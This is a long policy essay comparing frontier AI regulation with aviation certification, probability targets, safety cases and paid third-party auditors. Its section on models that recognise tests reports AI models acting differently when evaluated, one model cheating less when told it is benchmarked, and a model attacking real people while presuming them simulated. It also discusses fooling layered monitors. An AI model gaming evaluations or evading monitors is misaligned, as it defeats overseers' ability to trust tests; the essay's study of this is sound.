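The present system goes back to a 2003 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019). Two years later the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company sets up a unit of its own employees to make official findings. The company pays them, but they are supposed to act for the FAA. Boeing's authority covers the certification of designs, production and individual aircraft, according to the same report.

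By 2013, people outside the FAA were doing more than 90% of certification tasks, according to a government report cited in Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*. Delegation saves public money and draws on the people who know the design best. The FAA struggles to hire such people because companies like Boeing pay more. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019) reports that European regulators use similar arrangements.

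The FAA still needs staff to supervise its delegates. A 2015 audit found that the agency had no comprehensive way to determine how many certification staff it needed. In 2018, Congress nevertheless expanded the FAA's authority to delegate, before the first of two crashes that drew attention to the practice.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In January 2012, Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX by amending the certificate of an existing aircraft whose basic design dated from the 1960s. The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted higher and farther forward. When the nose was already pointing steeply up, these engines tended to push it up further. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to bring the nose down.

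According to Brookings, Boeing reportedly chose this workaround to avoid a redesign that would have required slow recertification and expensive pilot retraining. It was also racing its rival Airbus. The FAA still describes the MAX's differences from its predecessor as "minor changes", which is hard to reconcile with its practice of using amended certificates for major changes.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly force the nose down in normal flight. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds, so it rated such a failure as less than catastrophic. During development, Boeing increased the tail movement the software could command at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and allowed it to act at lower speeds.

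Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents that described this change. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials responsible for training.

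Boeing employees did nearly all the analysis of the system, and two FAA employees who were relatively unfamiliar with it reviewed their work. An outside task force concluded that the FAA would probably have looked harder at the dangerous features if it had known the technical details. The agency certified the aircraft in March 2017.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave pilots instructions for handling a similar failure but required no change to the software while Boeing prepared a fix. FAA analysts estimated in December that an unmodified fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes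 to 346.

China grounded the MAX the next day, and Indonesia followed within hours. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March. That evening the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the plane. Canada acted on 13 March and the United States later the same day, after satellite data and wreckage pointed to a link between the crashes.

The FAA had the most information about the Boeing 737 MAX but was among the last regulators to ground it. Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe before the FAA would certify it, but once it was in service, the FAA waited for evidence that it was dangerous. Other governments thought two similar crashes in five months were enough. The power to withdraw a product is much less useful if the regulator that approved it demands strong proof before admitting a mistake.

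The grounding lasted 20 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Investigators disagreed about how much of the system to blame. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), a House committee found a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and too little oversight by the FAA. A special committee of outside experts called the certification process effective and opposed any move to "systematically dismantle" it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The two findings are compatible because delegation had worked for decades on many aircraft but depended on honest disclosure and on FAA staff who understood what they were reading. Both were missing when the MAX was certified.

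Congress kept delegation but tightened supervision. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also set penalties for company managers who interfere with delegated staff, and told the FAA to require manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, which the agency and industry had earlier agreed to leave voluntary. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, FAA employees now approve or reject each new member of the delegated units at companies that hold type certificates, and a permanent office oversees the programme.

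Under the stricter oversight, new approvals take longer than ever, partly because of the 2020 law, Broderick reports in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation*. The oversight also can't catch every fault. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place, a production mistake unrelated to the design. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day.

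### The accident record

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jan Reig Torra estimated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell 39-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The later period includes both MAX crashes.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to certification, because other changes happened over the same decades and there was no fleet of uncertified airliners for comparison. Engines became more reliable, pilots began to train in realistic simulators, and airlines installed devices that warn of nearby aircraft and rising ground. Investigators traced the causes of crashes, and pilots could report errors confidentially. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels et al., 2024) cites research attributing as many as 70% of aviation accidents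 to human factors such as communication and decision-making, which design approval can only partly address.

The parts of the system also improve one another. Investigators find out why an aircraft crashed, regulators order repairs, and the lesson can become a rule that the next design must meet. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, attributes aviation's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and the management of risks in service. An AI law that copied only certification would leave out much of what may have made flying safe.

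### Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, Amodei argues that it is no longer enough to make developers disclose their safety practices and test results, the main requirement of the laws Anthropic had previously supported. His reason is that models have become like cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He names the FAA as a template. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test powerful models, and the government could have a release "blocked or reversed" if the model fell short. He adds that future systems may resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter rules.

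The rules proposed in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial conditions would exempt universities and small companies, including a small company that trained a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make more sense as training becomes cheaper.

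The framework focuses on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would test for these risks, publish the results, and hire an independent evaluator to review their conclusions. A government agency could act if a developer skipped these steps, if the evaluator lacked independence or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Its remedies could include fines, a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

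Anthropic also lists ways to prevent abuse of these powers. Congress could make the agency go to court for each remedy, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second restriction would make the agency weaker than the FAA, which can ground an aircraft on its own judgement.

The framework is closer to the power to ground aircraft than to type certification. No airliner enters service until the FAA approves its design. Under the framework, a developer could release a model without the agency's prior consent, and the evaluator would review the developer's most recent risk report, which might be up to six months old. Amodei's essay implies a stricter check before release.

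OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days earlier, has nearly the opposite design. The federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. But it could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

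In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) doubts that an evaluation of this kind amounts to a gate. It would be least effective when the testing centre was busiest, a weakness shared by the 1938 drug law, which let a company start selling if officials ran out of time. Khan suggests giving the testers a limited extension if they run out of time. She acknowledges that OpenAI's design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public, but notes that publishing a warning does not stop a disaster and that liability applies only after one.

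Both companies would be subject to the rules they propose, which invites suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The high thresholds partly address the first charge, because small rivals would be exempt. But a growing company would still face a sudden cost when it crossed a threshold, an objection Khan raises to OpenAI's plan. She also points out that OpenAI's focus on catastrophic risks leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, which account for much of the everyday cost of complying with AI rules. Anthropic's four risk areas leave them out too. The companies' self-interest is a good reason for Congress to write the definitions itself, though it doesn't show that their proposals are wrong.

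The lack of agreed tests is a more serious obstacle. An aircraft manufacturer knows early on which rules its design must meet and what evidence will show that it does. Khan observes that no comparable methods exist for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and that OpenAI never defines the "severe risk" on which much of its plan depends. Anthropic concedes that a mature set of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Without agreed tests, a power to block releases would rest on the judgement of whichever experts the government consulted.

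### A grounding without a procedure

Two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline with an export-control order, the closest any government had come to grounding a frontier model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* called the response improvised.

The withdrawal was technically easier than grounding aircraft, because Anthropic could switch off its hosted models for every customer at once and did not have to locate and land hundreds of planes.

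The legal process was much weaker. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the government published neither the order nor its reasons for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* infers that the order probably relied on a 2018 law that officials had used fairly regularly to send private letters restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this use of export law as unprecedented and reported doubts about its legality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and argued that the power to block a model should come from a transparent process set out in statute.

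The models returned in stages. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), then lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Anthropic made only vague statements about what had changed technically. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again, by contrast, it published a directive listing the software, wiring and manual changes that each aircraft needed before flying, and other manufacturers could learn from that list.

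Withdrawing a model can also create danger. Allied governments were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical computer systems when the order cut them off without warning. An airline can often replace a grounded aircraft with another type, but a security team may have no equally capable model to switch to. A regulator would therefore need to weigh the risk of leaving a model in service against the harm of removing it.

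### How far a model resembles an aircraft

An airliner is certified for a defined use, which is carrying people and cargo between airports within stated limits of weight, speed and altitude. A general-purpose model might help with homework in one conversation and write attack software in the next. Corrigan and colleagues find that the FAA can already regulate AI on aircraft and in air traffic control, and they recommend relying mainly on existing agencies in the near term because those agencies understand their own industries. They acknowledge that some chatbots may not fit under any existing agency. An "FAA for AI" would therefore have to judge a technology apart from any particular use, whereas the FAA itself approaches AI through its uses in aviation.

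Aircraft engineers can also rely on well-understood physics. If a wing survives a very heavy load, they can be confident that it will survive a lighter one of the same kind. Testers can't assume an AI model that refuses a dangerous request will also refuse a slightly reworded version.

The FAA faces a form of this problem with AI in aircraft. In conventional software, engineers trace each detailed requirement to a broader one, up to what the whole aircraft must do. They can't do this for a trained network because nobody wrote the detailed requirements it follows. Engineers may also be unable to identify all the ways it could misbehave, which makes it hard to analyse the effects of failure. The agency's example of a large network has thousands of weights, while frontier models have billions or more. In 2024 the FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical AI systems within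 three to five years if research was focused and deliberate. Until then it wanted companies to gain experience with less critical functions, small drones and experimental aircraft.

Government testing of AI models would not end delegation to developers. Khan argues that the government could test the models itself because there are only about five frontier developers, and that this might be faster than building a private industry of assessors and easier to keep independent. This would solve the problem of volume but not the shortage of expertise. Officials would still depend on developers for access to the models and for much of the knowledge needed to test them, as the FAA depended on Boeing.

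Brookings identifies four conditions that make delegation risky: a company with reasons to withhold information, a complex product, an understaffed agency, and political influence over the agency. Frontier AI meets all of them. Boeing cut corners even though aircraft manufacturers know that a dangerous flaw will probably cause a crash soon and that investigators will trace the cause. An AI developer has less to fear if the harm is slow to appear or hard to link to a particular model.

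An aircraft also stays close to its certified design, while AI products change constantly. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. Engineers can assess a frozen system before it enters service. The manufacturer may train a better version on flight data, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often the manufacturer can update the system. Nobody can check every version of a learning system in advance, so regulators would have to assess the learning process itself. The FAA suggests such systems might need continuous monitoring or repeated certification, and it has given them a lower priority.

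Most frontier models have fixed weights between updates, so they belong mainly in the "learned" category. They could therefore be certified in principle, but aviation's process would be too slow. A developer that updated its model every month would produce 36 to 60 versions in the three to five years an amended type certificate usually takes. The distinction is also less clear for agents that save notes from earlier tasks and use them later, because their behaviour can change while their weights stay the same.

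A workable rule would have to exempt small updates. OpenAI proposes thresholds for deciding when a later version needs another evaluation. Anthropic would require a new public safety document when a model released for general use is materially more capable than its predecessors, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. Like aviation's distinction between major and minor changes, these rules would tempt developers to present significant changes as small ones. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to make the MAX look like a modest update, and important FAA staff did not learn that MCAS had become more powerful. An AI regulator that relied on developers to decide which updates were significant could also miss a dangerous change. The regulator would also need to see the smaller updates, and test some of them without waiting for the developer to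 report a problem.

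## Numerical safety targets and safety cases

Aircraft, reactors and oil platforms can't be perfectly safe, so their regulators have to decide how much danger to accept. Some set a numerical target, such as aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Some require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use and setting. Researchers and AI companies have borrowed both ideas for frontier models.

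### Three numbers and their legal force

The American rule for airliners never mentions one in a billion. It requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any design in which a single fault could cause one. The figure comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance that does not have the force of law. The guidance matches each grade of failure with a frequency:

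| Grade of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to accident statistics. In the 1970s there were roughly four accidents per million flight hours, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that made four per 10 million hours, and regulators aimed for less than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, divided the allowance equally among them:

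10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

An aircraft with 1,000 possible catastrophic failures could therefore meet the target for each one and still exceed the original allowance tenfold. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe, but it doesn't treat the figure as a goal for the accident rate. Meeting the figure is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

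For nuclear reactors, the American benchmark is one severely damaged core per 10,000 years of operation, or 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not include it in the safety goals it adopted in 1986. One commissioner suggested such a figure at the time, and an advisory committee proposed it the next year as a subsidiary objective, according to a staff paper (NRC, 1997). The committee later asked the commission to make it a fundamental goal, but was refused, as a member recalled in an NRC transcript. Another NRC paper describes the safety goals as a general guide that officials should not use to decide specific licences.

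Britain limits the risk to an individual. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, treats a risk as normally intolerable if the yearly chance of death is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that British nuclear regulation uses the same figures for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

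These figures are also guidance. The law requires a company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which in practice means taking a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A company therefore can't stop improving safety just because the risk is below the intolerable level. Critics of this principle, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), find it vague and think it can stifle innovation.

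A target for AI would need a unit. Flight hours work well for aviation because passengers' exposure to danger grows with time in the air. A limit on failures per conversation would let the total harm grow as people used the model more. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of one in a billion conversations would produce a failure every ten days on average. A limit on failures per year would avoid this, but the developer would have to predict how many people would use the model and for what.

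### Calculating a risk too small to test

A manufacturer cannot confirm the aviation target by flying, because the 3/n rule would require three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts, which are high enough to measure. The nuclear industry calls this probabilistic risk assessment.

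The calculation often starts with an event tree. Engineers choose an initial problem, then draw a branch for the success or failure of each safeguard. Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once every ten years. The emergency generators fail to start 1 time in 1,000, and if they fail, the crew is too late in restoring power 1 time in 10. The yearly frequency of core damage from this sequence is:

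0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001

That is 10⁻⁵ per year, a tenth of the benchmark. Engineers repeat the calculation for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and other initial problems, and add up the results.

A fault tree supplies the numbers for the branches. It starts from a failure, such as the loss of emergency power, and works down to the combinations of faults that could cause it. When several independent faults must happen together, engineers multiply their probabilities. When any one fault would be enough, they add the probabilities, provided they are small. If each of two generators fails to start 1 time in 50, both fail 1 time in 2,500, or 0.0004. If contaminated fuel in a shared tank stops both 6 times in 10,000, the total probability of losing emergency power is 0.0004 + 0.0006 = 0.001, the figure in the event tree.

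The FAA limits the chance that a hidden fault is present to 1 in 1,000. In its worked example, a part fails four times in a million hours and may stay broken for 1,000 hours before anyone notices. The chance that it is already broken when the aircraft needs it can reach 4 in 1,000, so the design does not comply, even though a crash would also require a second, much rarer fault.

The result depends on whether engineers thought of every important sequence and graded each one correctly. Boeing rated a failure of its MCAS software on the 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, so the ban on single faults that could cause a catastrophe did not prevent the software from relying on one sensor.

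### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a system has three safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail together 1 time in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that a single cause, such as a fire, disables all three safeguards 1 time in 1,000. Each safeguard can still fail 1 time in 100 overall, so testing them one at a time would show nothing unusual. But the chance of losing all three is now about 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times higher than if they failed independently. Making each safeguard more reliable barely helps unless the improvement also protects it from the shared cause.

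This happened at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011. An earthquake cut off the outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down. Including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, five cores have been badly damaged in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or about one in 4,000, compared with the American benchmark of one in 10,000. The comparison is rough because the reactors had different designs and three of the five failures had the same cause.

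The FAA warns that engineers may wrongly assume that systems are independent. It recommends separate studies of events that could damage several systems at once, such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres, and of design or maintenance mistakes common to several systems.

AI developers also rely on layers of safeguards. A company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type, and have a second model check the answers. Using one language model to monitor another is now common, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). If the two models learned from similar data, a request disguised as fiction might fool both. Attackers will also search for a disguise that defeats every layer, so multiplying the layers' separate failure rates could greatly understate the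 chance that they all fail.

### How a safety case works

A safety case has a main claim, an argument that divides it into smaller claims, and evidence for each of those. For an oil platform, the main claim might be that everyone on board can survive a gas fire. The operator could argue that the alarm will reach the whole crew, that a refuge will keep out smoke long enough for people to gather, and that they can get from there to the lifeboats. The evidence might include fire tests on the refuge walls and timed drills.

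The regulator then looks for weaknesses in the safety case. An inspector might ask what happens if the fire blocks the route to the lifeboats, or whether the wall that was tested is the same as the one on the platform. The operator has to answer the question or change the platform. In aircraft certification, the regulator and manufacturer begin with a list of requirements, whereas a safety case requires the operator to find the hazards itself. This suits unusual technology but requires more skill from reviewers.

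### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

Britain already required safety cases for nuclear sites and similar reports for large chemical plants when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Gas escaped and ignited, and the explosion wrecked the control room and broke through walls designed to resist fire but not blasts. The crew could not start the fire pumps, which had been switched to manual control to protect divers. Pipelines from other platforms kept feeding the fire, and 167 people died.

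Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in his 1990 report that every operator submit a safety case, because checking equipment against detailed rules had not made companies examine how a whole platform could fail. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator could run a platform in British waters only if the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case. Australia adopted a similar system offshore, and Britain extended the approach to its railways. The Ministry of Defence also used safety cases for military equipment.

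One safety case covered the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems, the main author, had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved when it handed over its work. Neither the company hired as an independent adviser nor the Ministry of Defence prevented this. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents that engineers would use, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage authors from assuming that a system was safe.

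There is little good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. British waters have not had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but such disasters were rare before 1988 too. Companies also installed better shut-off valves after the fire, and a new regulator took over, so the effect of safety cases is hard to isolate. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson found mostly anecdotes in their favour. She also warned that people asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and would do better to try to show that it is unsafe.

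### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold for frontier models. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used in training. A capability threshold is based on something a model can do, such as give useful help with a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a rule against any release that raises the chance of a certain attack by more than a stated number of percentage points.

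They think risk thresholds are the best of the three in principle, because a capability matters only if it leads to harm. A company that fixes its limit in advance also can't decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it might understate the risk to stay below the limit, and estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the latter. They want regulators eventually to set the acceptable level of risk, because that judgement is made on behalf of society.

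Suppose, for example, that a government will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a model enables a deadly biological attack. Analysts expect ten serious attempts a year, and think a model with a certain level of skill would raise each attempt's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. Without safeguards, the model would add about 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. To bring this down to 1 in 10,000, safeguards would have to stop 99% of the attempts from getting useful help. The developer could then require safeguards this strong for any model with that level of skill. Setting such a rule is difficult because nobody has good data on how many people will try, and if there are 100 attempts a year, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9%.

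According to Koessler and colleagues, companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and focused less on how likely that is. This can make a limit too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have other defences.

### Safety cases for AI

In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and three co-authors published *Safety Cases*, which described four ways a developer could argue that its model is safe. The developer could show that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. For very advanced systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had already proved trustworthy. In November, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for the first argument, applied to cyberattacks. A developer using it breaks a possible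 attack into tasks, tests the model on simpler versions of them, and argues that a model that fails those can't carry out the attack.

Arguments from incapability are the easiest to test, but they stop being valid as models become more capable. The other arguments require evidence about how safeguards will perform against attackers, or how a model will behave when it has a real opportunity to do harm.

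Company frameworks now contain parts of this approach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets capability thresholds and requires reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not set an acceptable probability for such harm. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities.

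Anthropic published one of the fuller arguments in October 2025. It examined whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or the company on its own initiative, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The evaluator METR reviewed the argument. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation for Mythos 5.2 included tests under the company's own safety policy and an alignment risk update. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the update as a "delta", a statement of changes from an earlier assessment. Updating an earlier assessment saves work, as amending an aircraft certificate does, but a reviewer has to check that the old argument still holds for the new model.

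These companies write their own safety cases and also decide whether the arguments are good enough. An offshore operator, by contrast, has to persuade a regulator, which can otherwise keep its platform shut. Without such a regulator, outsiders can criticise the reasoning in a published safety case but can't make the company act on the criticism.

### Missing data and adaptive attackers

Reactor engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because similar pumps have run for many years. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophic failures, and their models change too often to build one up. They can measure how often a filter misses a known type of dangerous request, but to turn that into a yearly risk they would have to guess how many attackers there are, what they will try, and what else might stop them.

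Attackers also adapt to a filter, so its past success rate is a poor guide to how well it will work in future. Engineers who protect reactors from sabotage face the same problem. They usually specify how strong an attack the defences must withstand, because they can't calculate how often attacks will happen.

Aviation offers a precedent for regulating some risks without a numerical target. The FAA exempts certain failures of escape slides and emergency lighting from its probability analysis because too many factors determine how an evacuation unfolds, and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. For design errors in complex software, aviation regulators rely mainly on a disciplined development process rather than a calculated failure rate. Requiring AI developers to prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate would therefore be stricter than aviation practice.

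### Models that recognise tests

A safety case also depends on a system behaving in use as it did in tests. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars to make them pollute less in tests than on the road. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect an official laboratory test, and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions from moving cars, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

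AI models can also recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure does not measure how often the model behaved differently as a result.

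Some evidence suggests that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Anthropic's own audit found signs in 43% of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did little to estimate how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

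A small experiment came closer to the Volkswagen pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that they could complete by cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the result, which comes from a single task, very tentative.

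OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A test can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

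A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model appears to treat the situation as simulated.

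An AI model differs from Volkswagen's deceptive software, which engineers wrote on purpose and investigators could eventually read. A model can learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, and nobody can find the relevant instruction in its weights. Developers can still use the method that caught Volkswagen, which is to compare test results with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. For a new model, however, those data arrive only after people have started using it.

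### Doing without absolute probabilities

Supporters of capability thresholds reply that a developer can make a sound decision without knowing the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If a model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus, the number of novices who want to make one matters much less. Koessler and colleagues accept capabilities as an imperfect stand-in for risk because capabilities are easier to measure. But a company that ignores likelihood altogether has no principled way to choose the threshold.

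Another option is to measure relative risk. Researchers can randomly assign some people to use a model and others to use only existing tools, then compare how well each group does on a harmless task that resembles part of an attack. Like a drug trial, this can give a reliable estimate of how much the model helps, but it doesn't show whether the existing risk was acceptable. The baseline also has to stay fixed, because small increases accumulate if developers compare each model only with the one before. Ten successive increases of 20% would raise the risk to about six times its original level.

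The aviation rule against single faults may be easier to apply to AI than the billion-hour target. A similar rule would bar the release of a highly capable model if one jailbreak could defeat all its safeguards. Testers could search for such a jailbreak without estimating how often attackers would find it, but failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

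## Independent verifiers and who pays them

Government inspectors can't check everything that governments regulate, so in many countries the government sets a standard and a private body checks whether companies meet it. The company being checked usually chooses and pays that body. Accountants audit listed companies this way, and private inspectors certify food, timber and medical devices. Several American proposals from 2026 would extend this arrangement to frontier models.

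Regulators like private verifiers because these firms can pay specialists more than a government can and hire more of them when demand rises, and taxpayers don't bear the cost. Their staff also work for a separate organisation from the company they check, unlike the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

A verifier paid by the company it checks may lose that client to a more lenient rival if it reports serious faults. This can distort reports even without a bribe, because the company chooses whom to hire next year. The people who rely on the report, such as investors or patients, have no say in who writes it and seldom see the work behind it.

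### A randomised test in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution three times a year and reported the results to the state regulator.

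The system's safeguards limited each team to auditing 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify auditors for false reports. Plants still shopped for cheap audits. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a full audit cost about 40,000, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

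The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system they changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that the plant could not choose or dismiss one.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
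4. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how accurate these repeat visits showed them to be.

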